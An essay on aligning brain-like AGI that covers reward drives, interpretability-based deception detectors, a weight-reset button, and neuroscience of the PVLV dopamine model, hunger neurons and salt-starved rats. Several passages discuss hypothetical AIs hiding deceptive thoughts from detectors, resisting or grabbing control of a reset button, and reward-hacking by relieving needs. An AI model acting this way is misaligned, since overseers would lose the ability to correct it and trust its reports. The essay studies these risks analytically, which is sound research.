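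Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. They solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the action. Solving the task would have earned them more. On every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and still reaching the goal. When each reset deducted 0.1 points, the agents solved the task in every run.

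The failed agents' behaviour stayed close to random rather than developing into skilful cheating, so the easy relief seems to have stopped them from learning. A planner with a good world model might have found the better strategy. Even so, the result shows a limit of incentive diagrams, which can establish that an agent has no reason to abandon its task but not that it will ever learn to do it.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

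To address undetected lies, Byrnes prefers a "non-behaviourist" reward, which depends partly on what the AI is thinking. If a detector responds to the thought "I am deceiving my supervisor", the AI loses 10 points whether or not the supervisor notices. Byrnes thinks human compassion works this way.

He considers non-behaviourist rewards necessary for a safe brain-like AGI but not sufficient. Curiosity is one such reward, and he thinks it makes matters worse. For example, an AI curious enough about the digits of π might cover the Earth with computers to calculate them.

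The detector, rather than the supervisor, would now have to provide the 20% detection rate needed in the reporting example. That may be easier than close supervision, because the AI can't deliberately deceive someone without representing what it is doing. But the AI has much more influence over its own thoughts than over a supervisor.

The AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz warn against training an AI on the output of a tool that reads its thoughts, because this rewards the AI partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts the tool cannot detect. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees that such training would almost certainly be a bad idea for language models.

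He argues that a brain-like AGI is different because it stores beliefs and desires separately. The detector reads the beliefs, which the AI learns by predicting what it will observe, while the reward changes only the desires. In his view, penalising the AI for a deceptive thought therefore makes it want that thought less, but doesn't directly rewrite the thought into a form that the detector misses.

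A week later, Byrnes added a footnote that weakens the argument. Suppose the AI already has two ways to think about deceiving someone, and only one sets off the detector. The reward won't create the undetected version, but if the AI uses it, the reward will encourage the AI to use it again. The reward could also strengthen a version that the detector partly misses, and gradually lead the AI to one that the detector misses completely.

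One commenter suggested that people's detectors might be robust because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful for so much else. Byrnes replied that usefulness protects the model but not its connection to the detector. Someone can understand that another person is angry and have no innate reaction to it. He suspects, though it has not been established, that many autistic adults are in this position because they learned as children to steer their attention away from reactions that were overwhelming.

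Separating beliefs from desires is an advantage over language models, but it removes only the most direct pressure to hide thoughts. The planner still selects what to think about, and it favours thoughts that score well. Byrnes says only that the approach is not obviously doomed and deserves more study.

### The reset button

If the learned system can go wrong in many ways, people will want to be able to correct it quickly. Byrnes has suggested that a brain-like design makes this possible, because people write the rule the steering subsystem uses to combine the predictions for different drives. Changing that rule would immediately change what the AI wants, without retraining.

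Suppose an AI can work on an interesting puzzle or finish a user's report. It predicts 8 points of curiosity and 2 of helpfulness from the puzzle, and 1 point of curiosity and 6 of helpfulness from the report. With equal weights, the puzzle wins by 10 to 7. If someone cuts the weight on curiosity to 0.2, the report wins by 6.2 to 3.6. Byrnes compares changing the weights to turning a car's steering wheel, which has to act immediately to be safe.

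A commenter asked whether the AI would allow a reset. The commenter first thought it might, because its evaluator would have no experience of a reset and might be as unmoved by the idea as Byrnes is by cocaine. The commenter then rejected this, arguing that an AI playing a video game avoids a dangerous enemy even if it has never lost to one, because it values winning and can see that the enemy would prevent it from winning. Similarly, an AI that values solving the puzzle can see that a reset would stop it from doing so. It would welcome changes that served its present goals and resist most others.

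Byrnes agreed that, other things being equal, an AGI with preferences about the future "would definitely want to grab control of that button". He revised his text to say so, and added that he had no good plan for using the button anyway.

The objection assumes that an AI will protect its goals in order to achieve them. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as self-protection and power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis strongly enough to show that AI will disempower humanity. But the commenter's argument requires only the much weaker claim that the AI will want something the reset would prevent, see the reset coming and be able to stop it.

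Potham and Harms (2025) propose giving an AI the single overriding aim of helping chosen people to guide, correct and control it. Such an AI would try to keep the button working. But a brain-like AGI would have to acquire this aim before the handoff that Byrnes finds terrifying.

People might also press the button before the AI expected it, and the new weights would then apply to its thoughts about the button too. Even this would work only if the AI's predictions were accurate. Suppose the AI had come to see the puzzle as a way of helping the user, and predicted 7 points of helpfulness from it instead of 2. After the reset, the puzzle would score 8.6, which is still higher than the report's score.

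## Simulations of the brain's reward circuits: the PVLV model

An evaluator drifts less if something restricts when it learns and what it learns from. PVLV (pronounced "Pavlov"), a computer simulation of the brain's reward circuits, has an explicit rule for both. It models how an animal learns that a cue, such as a tone, predicts a reward, such as juice. From this it calculates how strongly the midbrain's dopamine cells should fire at each moment.

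PVLV stands for primary value, the system for rewards themselves, and learned value, the system for cues that predict them. *PVLV* (O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, 2007) proposed the model as an alternative to temporal-difference learning that fits the brain's anatomy better. *Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning* (Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, 2010) reviewed the biological evidence and added a response to novel stimuli. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) added punishments and several more brain areas.

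### Fixed and learned parts

The 2007 model has four parts, two for each system. The table also lists the main parts that appear in the 2020 version.

| Part | Brain area | Input | Effect on dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary value, excitatory (PVe) | Lateral hypothalamus | Hardwired, from rewards | Excites them when a reward arrives |
| Primary value, inhibitory (PVi) | "Patch" neurons of the ventral striatum | Learned, from cues and timing signals | Inhibits them when a reward is due |
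| Learned value, excitatory (LVe) | Central amygdala | Learned, from cues | Excites them when a cue appears |
| Learned value, inhibitory (LVi) | "Patch" neurons of the ventral striatum | Learned slowly, from cues | Inhibits them when a familiar cue appears |
| Links between cues and outcomes (2020) | Basolateral amygdala | Hardwired from rewards and punishments, learned from cues and contexts | Excites or restrains them through the central amygdala |
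| Quick response to cues (2020) | "Matrix" neurons of the ventral striatum | Learned, from cues | Excites or inhibits them through the lateral habenula |
| Source of pauses (2020) | Lateral habenula | Hardwired, adding up rewards, punishments and learned expectations | Inhibits them when things go worse than expected |
| Relay (2020) | Pedunculopontine nucleus, in the brainstem | Hardwired, from the amygdala | Excites them when amygdala activity rises |

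The hypothalamus belongs to the steering subsystem, and the central amygdala is the model's closest equivalent to a learned evaluator. Learning changes only the connections that carry cues, contexts and timing signals. The connections from the amygdala and striatum to the dopamine cells are fixed, as are the pathways for the innate signals. The 2020 simulation has four kinds of reward and four kinds of punishment, each with its own pathway. Learning can attach a cue to any of these, but it cannot add new kinds of reward or punishment.

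### How the burst moves from the reward to the cue

The inhibitory half of the primary value system learns, at every moment, to match the reward that is actually arriving:

change in PVi weight = ε × (PVe − PVi) × input

Here ε is the learning rate and the input is the activity of a cue or timing signal. The excitatory half of the learned value system follows nearly the same equation, but only while a reward is present or expected:

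change in LVe weight = ε × (PVe − LVe) × input

Dopamine cells signal PVe − PVi while a reward is present or expected, and LVe − LVi the rest of the time.

Imagine an animal that hears a tone, which stays on until juice worth 10 arrives. The juice always comes after the same delay, so a timing signal lets PVi respond at that moment and not before. With learning rates of 0.2 for LVe and 0.1 for PVi, and leaving out LVi for now, the bursts change like this:

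| Trial | Burst at the tone | Burst at the juice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.1 |

On the fifth trial the two bursts add up to 12.5, more than the value of the juice, because two separate systems are learning side by side. Recordings from real dopamine cells also show a long period with strong bursts at both moments, and Mollick and colleagues reproduce this overlap. In simple forms of temporal-difference learning, one burst shrinks as the other grows, though some versions can produce the overlap too. If the juice doesn't arrive on trial 50, PVe is 0 and PVi is 9.9, so the cells fire well below their normal rate.

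LVi learns the same values as LVe, but more slowly. At a learning rate of 0.01, it would cut the burst at the tone to about 3.7 after 100 trials and 0.5 after 300. O'Reilly and colleagues included it because a familiar cue would otherwise keep producing full bursts and "massively" overtrain whatever the animal was doing at the time. As a side effect, LVi would also limit how much an animal could reward itself by returning to the same cue.

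### When learned values may change

LVe learns only while a reward is present or expected. Without this rule, it would learn that the tone is worth nothing, because there is no juice yet when the tone starts.

LVe also trains on PVe, the innate signal, rather than on dopamine. LVe produces dopamine bursts of its own. If those bursts could train it, a cue would raise its own value each time it appeared, until its connections reached their maximum strength and extinction became practically impossible. O'Reilly and colleagues say that under their rule actual rewards "have the final say" over every learned value.

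This removes bootstrapping from the evaluator. In the bakery example, the value of the smell of baking grew by about 10% with every walk to the door, although no cake ever came. In PVLV, the walk cannot raise that value. When no cake comes, the value falls if the person expected cake at the door and otherwise stays the same.

The rule would help with random drift as well. With noise at every step and one grounded update a week, the spread of the errors in the earlier example reached 18. If noise enters only when the evaluator learns, and it learns only from innate signals, the spread is

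0.01 / √(0.1 × 1.9) = 0.023

no matter how rare those signals are. But this covers only noise from the evaluator's own learning. Synaptic turnover would still add up between signals, and a changing world model could still alter what the evaluator's inputs mean.

The phrase "or expected" is a weak point, because an absent reward can lower a learned value only while PVi still predicts the reward, and PVi is itself learned. O'Reilly and colleagues found that LVe has to learn slightly faster than PVi. Otherwise, PVi stops predicting the reward too early and some of the cue's value remains.

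We can calculate the leftover for the tone by counting PVi as expecting juice while it is above 1, and stopping the juice after long training. With the learning rates used above, PVi falls below 1 after 22 trials, when LVe is down to 0.07. With the two rates swapped, PVi falls below 1 after 11 trials, when LVe is still 3.1, and LVe stays there however many more times the tone sounds without juice. An engineer who copied this rule would have to make sure that the part that controls when learning happens never fell below its threshold before the other part had been corrected.

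### The cost for long-range prediction

Temporal-difference learning passes value back from each moment to the one before it, so in principle a cue can gain value however long before the reward it appears. PVLV does not pass value back this way, and a cue gains value only if the brain's representation of it is still active when the reward arrives.

That makes PVLV robust when events are unpredictable. A dog learns that the jingle of a leash means a walk, even if its owner turns off the television and checks e-mail before they leave. O'Reilly and colleagues tested this by placing a random number of distracting stimuli (up to 3, 6 or 12) between a cue and a reward that came with a fixed probability. Even with the best settings they tried, the temporal-difference model often failed to produce a burst at the cue when delays were long and rewards were rare. PVLV still learned with up to 12 distractors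 and a reward on only 10% of trials. Animals also learn about as well with variable delays as with fixed ones.

The comparison gave PVLV two advantages, however. The cue stayed active throughout the delay, as PVLV requires, and the competing model used the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, without the memory traces that many researchers add. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that a better version of temporal-difference learning could probably handle the task.

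If the cue disappears before the reward, the brain has to keep it in mind until the reward arrives. Animals with damage to the hippocampus or prefrontal cortex have trouble learning when the cue disappears but not when it stays on, which fits the model well. Keeping a thought in mind is much harder over longer gaps. In the cake example, phoning the bakery could gain value only if the thought of the phone call were active at the first bite, perhaps days later. A general thought such as "getting that cake" might last, as in Byrnes's example of the bus ride to lunch, but most steps of a long plan would not.

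It also gives the learned system some power over its own training. Hazy and colleagues explain that PVLV began as part of a larger model, in which the basal ganglia learn what to hold in working memory. When a reward arrives, it reinforces whatever they are holding. The steering subsystem therefore sets the size of the reward, but a learned policy helps determine which thoughts become attractive. An AI that had to remember its own actions to learn from them might be able to avoid a lesson by forgetting them, much as the AI in the earlier example avoided one by thinking about its supervisor's bad mood.

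### Values borrowed from other cues

In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a tone predicts food. A light then comes on before the tone, with no food following, and the animal starts to respond to the light too. Here one learned value seems to train another, which the 2007 rule prevents within LVe.

O'Reilly and colleagues therefore predicted that second-order learning must happen outside the central amygdala. A lesion study by Hatfield and colleagues (1996) supports this, since damage to the basolateral amygdala disrupted second-order learning and damage to the central amygdala did not. The simulation by O'Reilly and colleagues is less convincing because it linked the light to the tone in a simulated cortex, so the light would lose its value if the tone did. In animals, responses to the light usually persist after the tone loses its value, and O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge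 that they did not simulate the more common mechanism.

In temporal-difference learning, one cue can train a second, which can train a third, and so on. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that this gives no reason for third-order conditioning to be harder than second-order. They found no published demonstration of third-order conditioning, only two works that described it as weak or absent. A lack of studies is weak evidence, but if animals can't get past second-order conditioning, people's long plans must depend on more than a chain of conditioned cues.

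In 2020 Mollick and colleagues relaxed the rule. Dopamine now helps to train the amygdala:

change in weight = ε × earlier input × (1 + |dopamine|) × (new activity − earlier activity)

"Activity" here means the receiving neuron's activity, which rewards can drive directly and dopamine can amplify or weaken. In the model, timing prevents a cue from training itself. Conditioning generally fails unless the cue starts at least 50 to 100 milliseconds before the reward, so a dopamine burst that the cue itself triggers comes too soon to cause learning.

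This allows second-order conditioning inside the amygdala and brings back a limited form of bootstrapping. I don't see how the timing limit alone would stop two cues that regularly follow one another from raising each other's value. Mollick and colleagues did not simulate that case, and pauses in dopamine when the reward fails to appear might well keep the values from rising this way.

The PVLV simulation of the light and the tone supports this more hopeful view. At first the light gains a positive value, although it reliably signals that no food is coming. Keeping the light active until food should have arrived made its value negative. Animals show a similar reversal after many pairings, as long as food still follows the tone on other trials. So a borrowed value can be temporary, but correcting it again requires the cue to be active at the right moment.

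### Old values that come back

Extinction in the 2007 model is mostly unlearning. Unlike the model, animals relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it, and the response often returns by itself if the place changes.

Mollick and colleagues explain this with two opposed groups of amygdala neurons. One group learns that the cue predicts a reward. The other learns from pauses in dopamine that the reward no longer comes, and suppresses the first group without erasing what that group learned. In the simulation, as in rats, relearning was faster than the original learning.

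An extinguished response returns outside the place where extinction happened, an effect called renewal. If an animal learns about a cue in box A and goes through extinction in box B, the response returns in box A and in an unfamiliar box C. If both stages took place in box A, the response returns in box B. The simulation reproduces this pattern, largely because its designers connected context information only to the extinction neurons. They call this an intentional oversimplification, though recordings from mice do show that the two groups of neurons receive different kinds of contextual input.

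Renewal makes it hard to check that an evaluator's predictions still match the innate signals, because the predictions can match after retraining and stop matching as soon as the surroundings change. An AI with this kind of extinction might lose a bad habit in the laboratory and regain it when deployed, without intending to deceive.

Some learned values are hard to correct. A cue that has come to mean "no reward this time" keeps its negative value however often it later appears alone. PVLV reproduces this because the cue alone creates almost no expectation, so almost nothing contradicts the negative value.

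### Signals that learning cannot fully cancel

Blocking is the finding that an animal learns little about a new cue if a familiar one already predicts the reward. In recordings, dopamine responses are only partly blocked, since a minority of cells respond to the new cue. Blocking is also incomplete in the 2020 simulation, because even a fully expected reward still activates the amygdala directly. Blocking is weaker still if the reward changes in kind, for example from chocolate milk to equally good vanilla milk. Incomplete blocking fits Byrnes's guess that an AI which first learned to earn reward by doing its task would still have some interest in its reward register.

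Prediction cancels the dopamine response to punishments less completely than the response to rewards. Even after long training, an expected puff of air still makes many dopamine cells pause their firing. Mollick and colleagues model this with a fixed factor that stops learned expectations from cancelling a punishment completely. They chose the factor to fit the recordings, so the match is not independent support for the model. Still, the factor is a simple way for the steering subsystem to keep some influence over a learner that predicts every outcome, and a designer could also apply it to other signals.

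### Lesions the model predicts

None of the simulations in the 2007 or 2020 work removes a part of the model. The claims about lesions are predictions based on which brain area does which job, and several agree with earlier experiments.

Animals with damage to the central amygdala are bad at learning to approach a cue for food, but the same damage after training leaves the habit intact. PVLV implies this result if the amygdala's bursts teach the habit and another area stores it. Disconnecting the central amygdala from the dopamine cells prevented animals from learning responses to a cue, while their responses to the food itself developed normally. In control terms, the innate signal can keep working after the learned evaluator can no longer influence training.

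Recording dopamine cells after a lesion would be a more direct test. Without the central amygdala, the burst at the cue should disappear. Without the patch neurons of the ventral striatum, rewards should keep causing full bursts and omitted rewards should cause no pauses. Mollick and colleagues add that switching off the patch neurons should interfere with extinction even in an animal with a healthy amygdala and prefrontal cortex.

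### A circuit without a planner

In nearly all of these simulations, rewards arrive on a schedule regardless of what the model does. The model has no plans and cannot discover that a different action would bring more juice, so it cannot manipulate the reward signal. It also cannot search for thoughts that activate its own dopamine cells. In the larger model of working memory, PVLV has trained a system that makes choices, but that system solves laboratory tasks and has no model of its own reward circuit.

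The simulation also leaves out much of the learned system. Mollick and colleagues supply by hand the timing signals that would come from the orbitofrontal cortex, and they leave inference by the cortex outside the model's scope. This is a large omission because the learned system can infer a cue's new value and pass it to the reward circuit. When monkeys had learned that two cues regularly swapped values, a single surprising result with one cue changed their dopamine response to the other, which they had not yet seen since the swap.

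Nobody has used PVLV to study what happens as the learned part grows. The simulated network handles a few cues over trials of about half a second. The model is good evidence that a fixed circuit can keep simple predictions tied to rewards, but it provides very little evidence about whether the same circuit could control a learned system that understands the circuit.

### Herd's case for aligning the critic

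Seth Herd, a co-author of the 2020 model, has since argued that this circuit matters for AI alignment. In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), he suggests that when people say they value something, even an abstract thing like freedom, they are reporting the output of a critic much like the one in the amygdala. If so, a brain-like AI would hold most of its values in one component, which people could read or edit without understanding the rest.

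Herd's example is a system that has already learned a good deal but is still under human control. People would prompt it to think about human flourishing, then press a "set value to max" button that strengthens every connection from the active concepts to the critic. He says this would not solve the whole problem, because someone would still have to choose the right concept and confirm that the system was thinking about it. He also worries that the values would shift later.

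PVLV shows how such a shift could happen. Under the 2007 rule, an edited value of 10 falls to 8 after the first time the system predicts an innate reward and gets none, and to about 5 after the third. If the system never predicts a reward in connection with flourishing, the value stays at 10, but then innate signals don't control it. The edit would last only if the innate rewards supported it or had no bearing on it.

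One commenter objected that a critic's response is not the same as a preference. He wrote that heroin would excite his reward system enormously, yet he doesn't want any. Someone who studied his reward circuitry in isolation would conclude that he valued heroin. Herd replied that a critic also evaluates imagined outcomes, and that his own critic gives a very low score to life as an addict. In his view, the critic is in charge, "minus generalization errors".

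I think Herd and the commenter are partly talking about different things. In PVLV, the response to taking heroin would belong to primary value, and the attitude to the idea of heroin would belong to learned value. The two can differ, as with Byrnes and cocaine. Herd's button would edit learned value. The commenter is right that this leaves the innate response unchanged, so one dose could undo the edit.

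The harder objection was about wireheading, since if a thought about freedom can trigger dopamine, a person could feel rewarded just by thinking it. Herd had anticipated this and suggested that the critic learns to tell imagining from planning, as rodents learn that a blue light means the reward signaled by a red light won't come. Another commenter did not see how that would work. This commenter wrote that an "open-ended" critic that can value anything would be too easy to short-circuit, and that human values probably stay grounded in a few innate social motives. Even those motives can go wrong when members of a group reward one another with admiration, as in a cult, until their beliefs threaten their survival.

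Herd answered that imagined rewards are always weaker than real ones. A hunter who daydreams about fresh meat all afternoon will be very hungry by evening, and the critic will then assign the daydream a lower value. This is a reasonable account of hunger, since an empty stomach provides a corrective signal within hours. It is less reassuring about freedom or human flourishing, where there may never be an innate signal that the daydream was false. Herd also relied on a finding that rodents exploring a new cage show dopamine activity about once a second. He cited it from memory and said he would change his mind if he was wrong about it.

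Herd makes a related case in *Steering subsystems*, also from 2023, though he uses the term differently from Byrnes. He means parts that make a system more agentic, including ones that developers might add to a language model. The more sophisticated ones represent goals and break them into subgoals. Herd expects such additions to be tempting and dangerous, because they could increase capabilities quickly and because "prevent human interference" is a useful subgoal. But he thinks aligning the steering part is somewhat simpler than aligning everything it steers. For a brain-like AI, that advantage would depend on the critic keeping the values people gave it while the rest of the system went on learning. People would first need to still be able to reprogram the critic once the system knows enough for the new values to mean anything, a condition Herd named in his reply about heroin.

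## Animal experiments on small circuits that command, and are deceived by, a learning brain

PVLV's simulated reward circuit has almost no competition from a learned system. In a live animal, an innate signal competes with habits, memories and other needs, and researchers can switch the signal on artificially to see how much behaviour changes. Most of this evidence comes from mice and rats, and much of it concerns hunger and the need for salt. A very small circuit can change the whole animal's behaviour, but false predictions can temporarily reduce the circuit's activity, and an electrode or a drug can bypass it.

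### Eight hundred hunger neurons

AgRP neurons, named after the agouti-related protein they produce, are cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal goes without food. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011) gave some of these cells in mice a protein that makes them fire in response to light. Activating only 800 of them was enough to start voracious eating within minutes. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so this is roughly one in 90,000.

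The virus that delivered the protein missed some cells, so the number of responsive neurons varied from mouse to mouse. Mice responded more strongly when they had more of these neurons or received faster or longer stimulation. *How to control eating behavior*, a news report from the oil chemists' society AOCS, says that stimulated mice ate about 20 times as much in an hour as controls.

The mice ate rather than drank, even though they had no training and no earlier experience of the light. They can't have learned to associate the light with food, so the link between these neurons and eating must already have been there.

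In several experiments, mice stopped eating after researchers removed this signal by silencing or destroying their AgRP neurons, although *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* notes conflicting evidence. The mice that stopped eating presumably still recognised food but, in Zador's terms, did not care about it.

This is good evidence that an innate signal can change behaviour in the way it evolved to, but the test was easy, because a caged mouse with food in front of it has few reasons not to eat. The light also kept the neurons firing during the meal, which does not normally happen.

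### A lever that predicts something disgusting

A harder test sets the innate signal against something the animal has learned. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, ran such a test on 12 female rats with a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats usually refuse to drink this, so the researchers squirted it into their mouths through an implanted tube. Before each squirt of salt water, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A second lever, with a different sound, preceded a squirt of sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The levers did not control anything.

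After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of a severe sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the lever again, without any salt.

The rats went straight to the salt lever. They sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the control lever. More than 80% of them also made the mouth movements that rats make when something tastes good, although they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium. About five days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, they had lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

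The rats changed their behaviour before they had experienced a single pleasant taste of salt, whereas an evaluator that learned only from experienced rewards would have taken longer. Suppose the lever has a learned value of −3, the taste of salt is now worth +3, and the learning rate is 0.25. The lever's value would rise to −1.5 after one pleasant taste, −0.4 after two and +0.5 after three.

Berridge's group had already proposed an explanation in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). In the form that Robinson and Berridge use, the pull of a cue is

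(learned reward + log κ) + γ × value of the next moment

where κ (kappa) depends on the state of the body. In the state in which the animal learned about the cue, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value applies unchanged. If the learned reward is −3 and nothing else is expected, the cue becomes attractive once log κ is above 3. Adding a term matters here, because multiplying −3 by any number above 1 would make the lever more repellent.

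The formula does not explain how κ rises for the salt lever alone. If κ rose for every cue, the rats should also have become keener on the other two levers. So the brain must have stored the fact that this lever predicts a salty taste, separately from how unpleasant the taste was. Robinson and Berridge draw the same conclusion, and add that earlier practice with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat a metal lever as attractive.

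The researchers also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the ventral striatum, seeing the lever while short of salt raised Fos by 1,700% over normal. The shortage alone had a smaller effect. These results may not mean that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens does the re-weighting, because *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors there left salt appetite unchanged.

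### Byrnes on the salt-starved rats

On Byrnes's theory, the stored fact about the salty taste is the output of a Thought Assessor. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he proposes that the rat's learned system makes the same prediction, something like "salt is about to arrive", whether or not the rat needs salt. The steering subsystem uses an innate rule to combine this prediction with the state of the body, and produces a positive signal only if the body needs salt. The lever can therefore become attractive at once, without retraining. Changing the weights in an AI's reward code, as in Byrnes's comparison with a steering wheel, would rely on the same principle.

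His earlier essay, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), considered other ways for the steering subsystem to find out that the rat was thinking about salt. One was to reward the cortex for sending a "salt" signal whenever the animal tasted salt. Byrnes came to doubt this, because the cortex could also learn to send the signal whenever the animal needed salt, whether or not any was coming. He preferred a separate predictor trained on the taste itself. He has since marked the essay as deprecated, though he kept this part of the idea. (Both essays say that the rats changed almost instantly after the injection. The paper's "instant" refers to their first sight of the lever, the next day.)

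Another experiment seems to contradict the salt result. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine let hungry rats press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then disconnected the lever and chain and tested the rats when the animals were thirsty but not hungry. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain.

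Byrnes suspects that timing mainly explains the difference. The salt lever was out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as soon as it withdrew. The thirsty rats would have had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He thinks predictions of particular bodily events, such as tasting salt, reach only a few seconds or steps ahead, while the prediction of overall value reaches much further. One of Balleine's studies fits this well. Rats that had learned to work for food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but did not go and open the flap.

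He offers this tentatively. Salt and sugar water might simply differ, and the salt rats might have generalised from ordinary life, since they had probably sometimes eaten slightly salty food while slightly short of salt.

If Byrnes is right about timing, changing an innate signal quickly affects the last step of a plan but only slowly affects the earlier ones. An AI whose reward weights had just changed might then refuse to finish a harmful plan but still be keen to start it. That would help if all the harm came at the end, but not if the AI stole passwords on the way. Byrnes suspects that the fading is weaker in monkeys and people than in rats. In 2026 he added that some human bodily predictions seem to reach further than he had suggested.

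In a comment under *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, Yudkowsky objected to the claim that the genome had installed a goal in the rat. He wrote that evolution selected for leaving descendants and produced an animal with no concept of doing so. Byrnes replied that he was comparing AI programmers with the genome, which builds the steering circuits, and not with evolution, which searches blindly for a genome. The experiment supports Byrnes's narrower claim that a small innate rule can redirect learned behaviour towards its target. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to choosing the rule, because a rule about salt can work perfectly without producing what its designer ultimately wanted.

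### Hunger neurons go quiet before the meal

AgRP neurons in a hungry mouse become less active when it sees and smells food, mostly before it starts eating. Researchers used to think that the neurons followed hormones and nutrients in the blood, so their activity fell gradually as an animal digested its food. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, tested this by making the cells glow more brightly when active and recording the light through an optical fibre. In ten mice that had fasted overnight, the sight and smell of a food pellet reduced the signal by 37% within five minutes. On average, 96% of the drop came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect. A separate recording study, *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, also found rapid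 responses to food cues.

Better food produced a larger drop, 54% for peanut butter. Peanut butter that the mice could see and smell but not reach still produced a 39% drop after two minutes. The smell of hidden peanut butter produced a drop of only 12% after one minute, and the effect disappeared within eight minutes.

The drop behaves like a forecast of the coming meal. Beutler, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Dynamics of gut-brain communication underlying hunger* that mice with a larger drop at the sight of food ate more in the next 20 minutes, though the size of the drop explained only about a third of the variation in how much they ate. A bacterial toxin that made mice feel ill reduced the drop from 35% to 13% and the amount they ate from 0.57 grams to 0.10.

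At least part of the forecast is learned. Chen's mice responded to chocolate the first time they encountered it, but by the fourth time they responded more than twice as fast. The forecast can also be wrong. When it is, the prediction quiets the innate signal even though the body is as short of food as before, which is a case of input influence.

Neurons that drive eating fall quiet before eating begins, which is also odd. Chen and colleagues suggest that hunger is unpleasant and finding food brings relief, but the animal learns that the relief won't last unless it eats. If they are right, the early quiet is a forecast that the animal will eat, and something has to check that forecast later.

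### The gut audits the forecast

Beutler and colleagues showed fasting mice chocolate that was caged so they couldn't eat it. AgRP activity was down 20% after five minutes but only 7% after twenty, although the chocolate was still there. When the mice could eat the chocolate, activity was still down 25% at twenty minutes, and it stayed low after the researchers took the chocolate away.

To find out what made the difference, the team put food into the stomach through a tube, so the mice neither saw nor tasted it. A liquid meal reduced AgRP activity within five minutes, and the reduction lasted. Water had almost no effect, so a full stomach was not enough. Sugar, fat and protein each reduced the activity, and more calories produced a larger drop, but the calorie-free sweetener sucralose had no effect. The liquid meal reduced activity on the first infusion, which suggests this response is innate.

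In a 2017 study described in Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System*, Zhenwei Su, Amber Alhadeff and their colleagues in Nicholas Betley's laboratory tested the forecast of calories and the check on it together. Mice learned to expect calories from a gel after eating it once. A calorie-free version then quieted the hunger neurons for only about 200 seconds.

So the steering subsystem acts on a learned forecast at once, and signals from the gut confirm or correct it a few minutes later. Several gut hormones seem to contribute, at different speeds. In Beutler's experiments, injected cholecystokinin had its largest effect after about 3 minutes, serotonin after 7 and peptide YY after 23. Leptin, a hormone from body fat, acted over hours.

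Someone designing an AI could copy this arrangement. For example, the AI might get credit as soon as it predicted that its repair would work, and lose the credit a day later unless an independent test confirmed that the repair had worked. As with hunger, this would work only for outcomes that a fixed sensor can measure soon afterwards.

Even if the circuit soon checks a prediction of food, a false prediction can still quiet it for a while. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave mice food for two minutes and then removed it. AgRP activity fell with a time constant of 15 seconds and recovered with a time constant of 258 seconds. If both changes followed simple exponential curves, about 70% of the total reduction in activity, summed over time, came after the food was removed. The mice could eat during those two minutes, but the researchers doubt that digestion explains the slow recovery.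 Nothing in these experiments suggests that mice seek out the sight of food just for the relief, but a planner that understood the delay might.

### Weak points in the audit

AgRP neurons responded much the same to plain glucose as to a complete liquid diet, so a mouse could quiet them with glucose alone and still become malnourished.

Diet can also damage the audit. *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* found that these neurons respond less to fat in obese mice. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* (2025) reported that a high-sugar diet weakens their response to glucose. After a month on this diet, mice still responded normally to drugs that imitate two gut hormones, so the fault probably lies elsewhere on the route from gut to brain. An animal that learns to prefer rich food can therefore unintentionally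 weaken the signal that should limit how much it eats.

Those drugs also quiet the neurons without any food, which shows that someone can fake the result of this check. In this case, doing so is useful for treating obesity.

Newer work makes forecast and audit harder to separate. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) traces part of the early effect to a circuit for smell. In *AgRP neuron activity predicts and tracks the glycemic response to oral glucose*, Glat, Bowen and colleagues find that even the response to sugar delivered to the stomach has two parts, one that predicts the later rise in blood sugar and one that follows it. The gut's early signal may therefore also be a forecast, but one based on better information. That would be consistent with Beutler's finding that sugar injected into the abdomen raised blood sugar for at least half an hour but quieted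 AgRP neurons only briefly.

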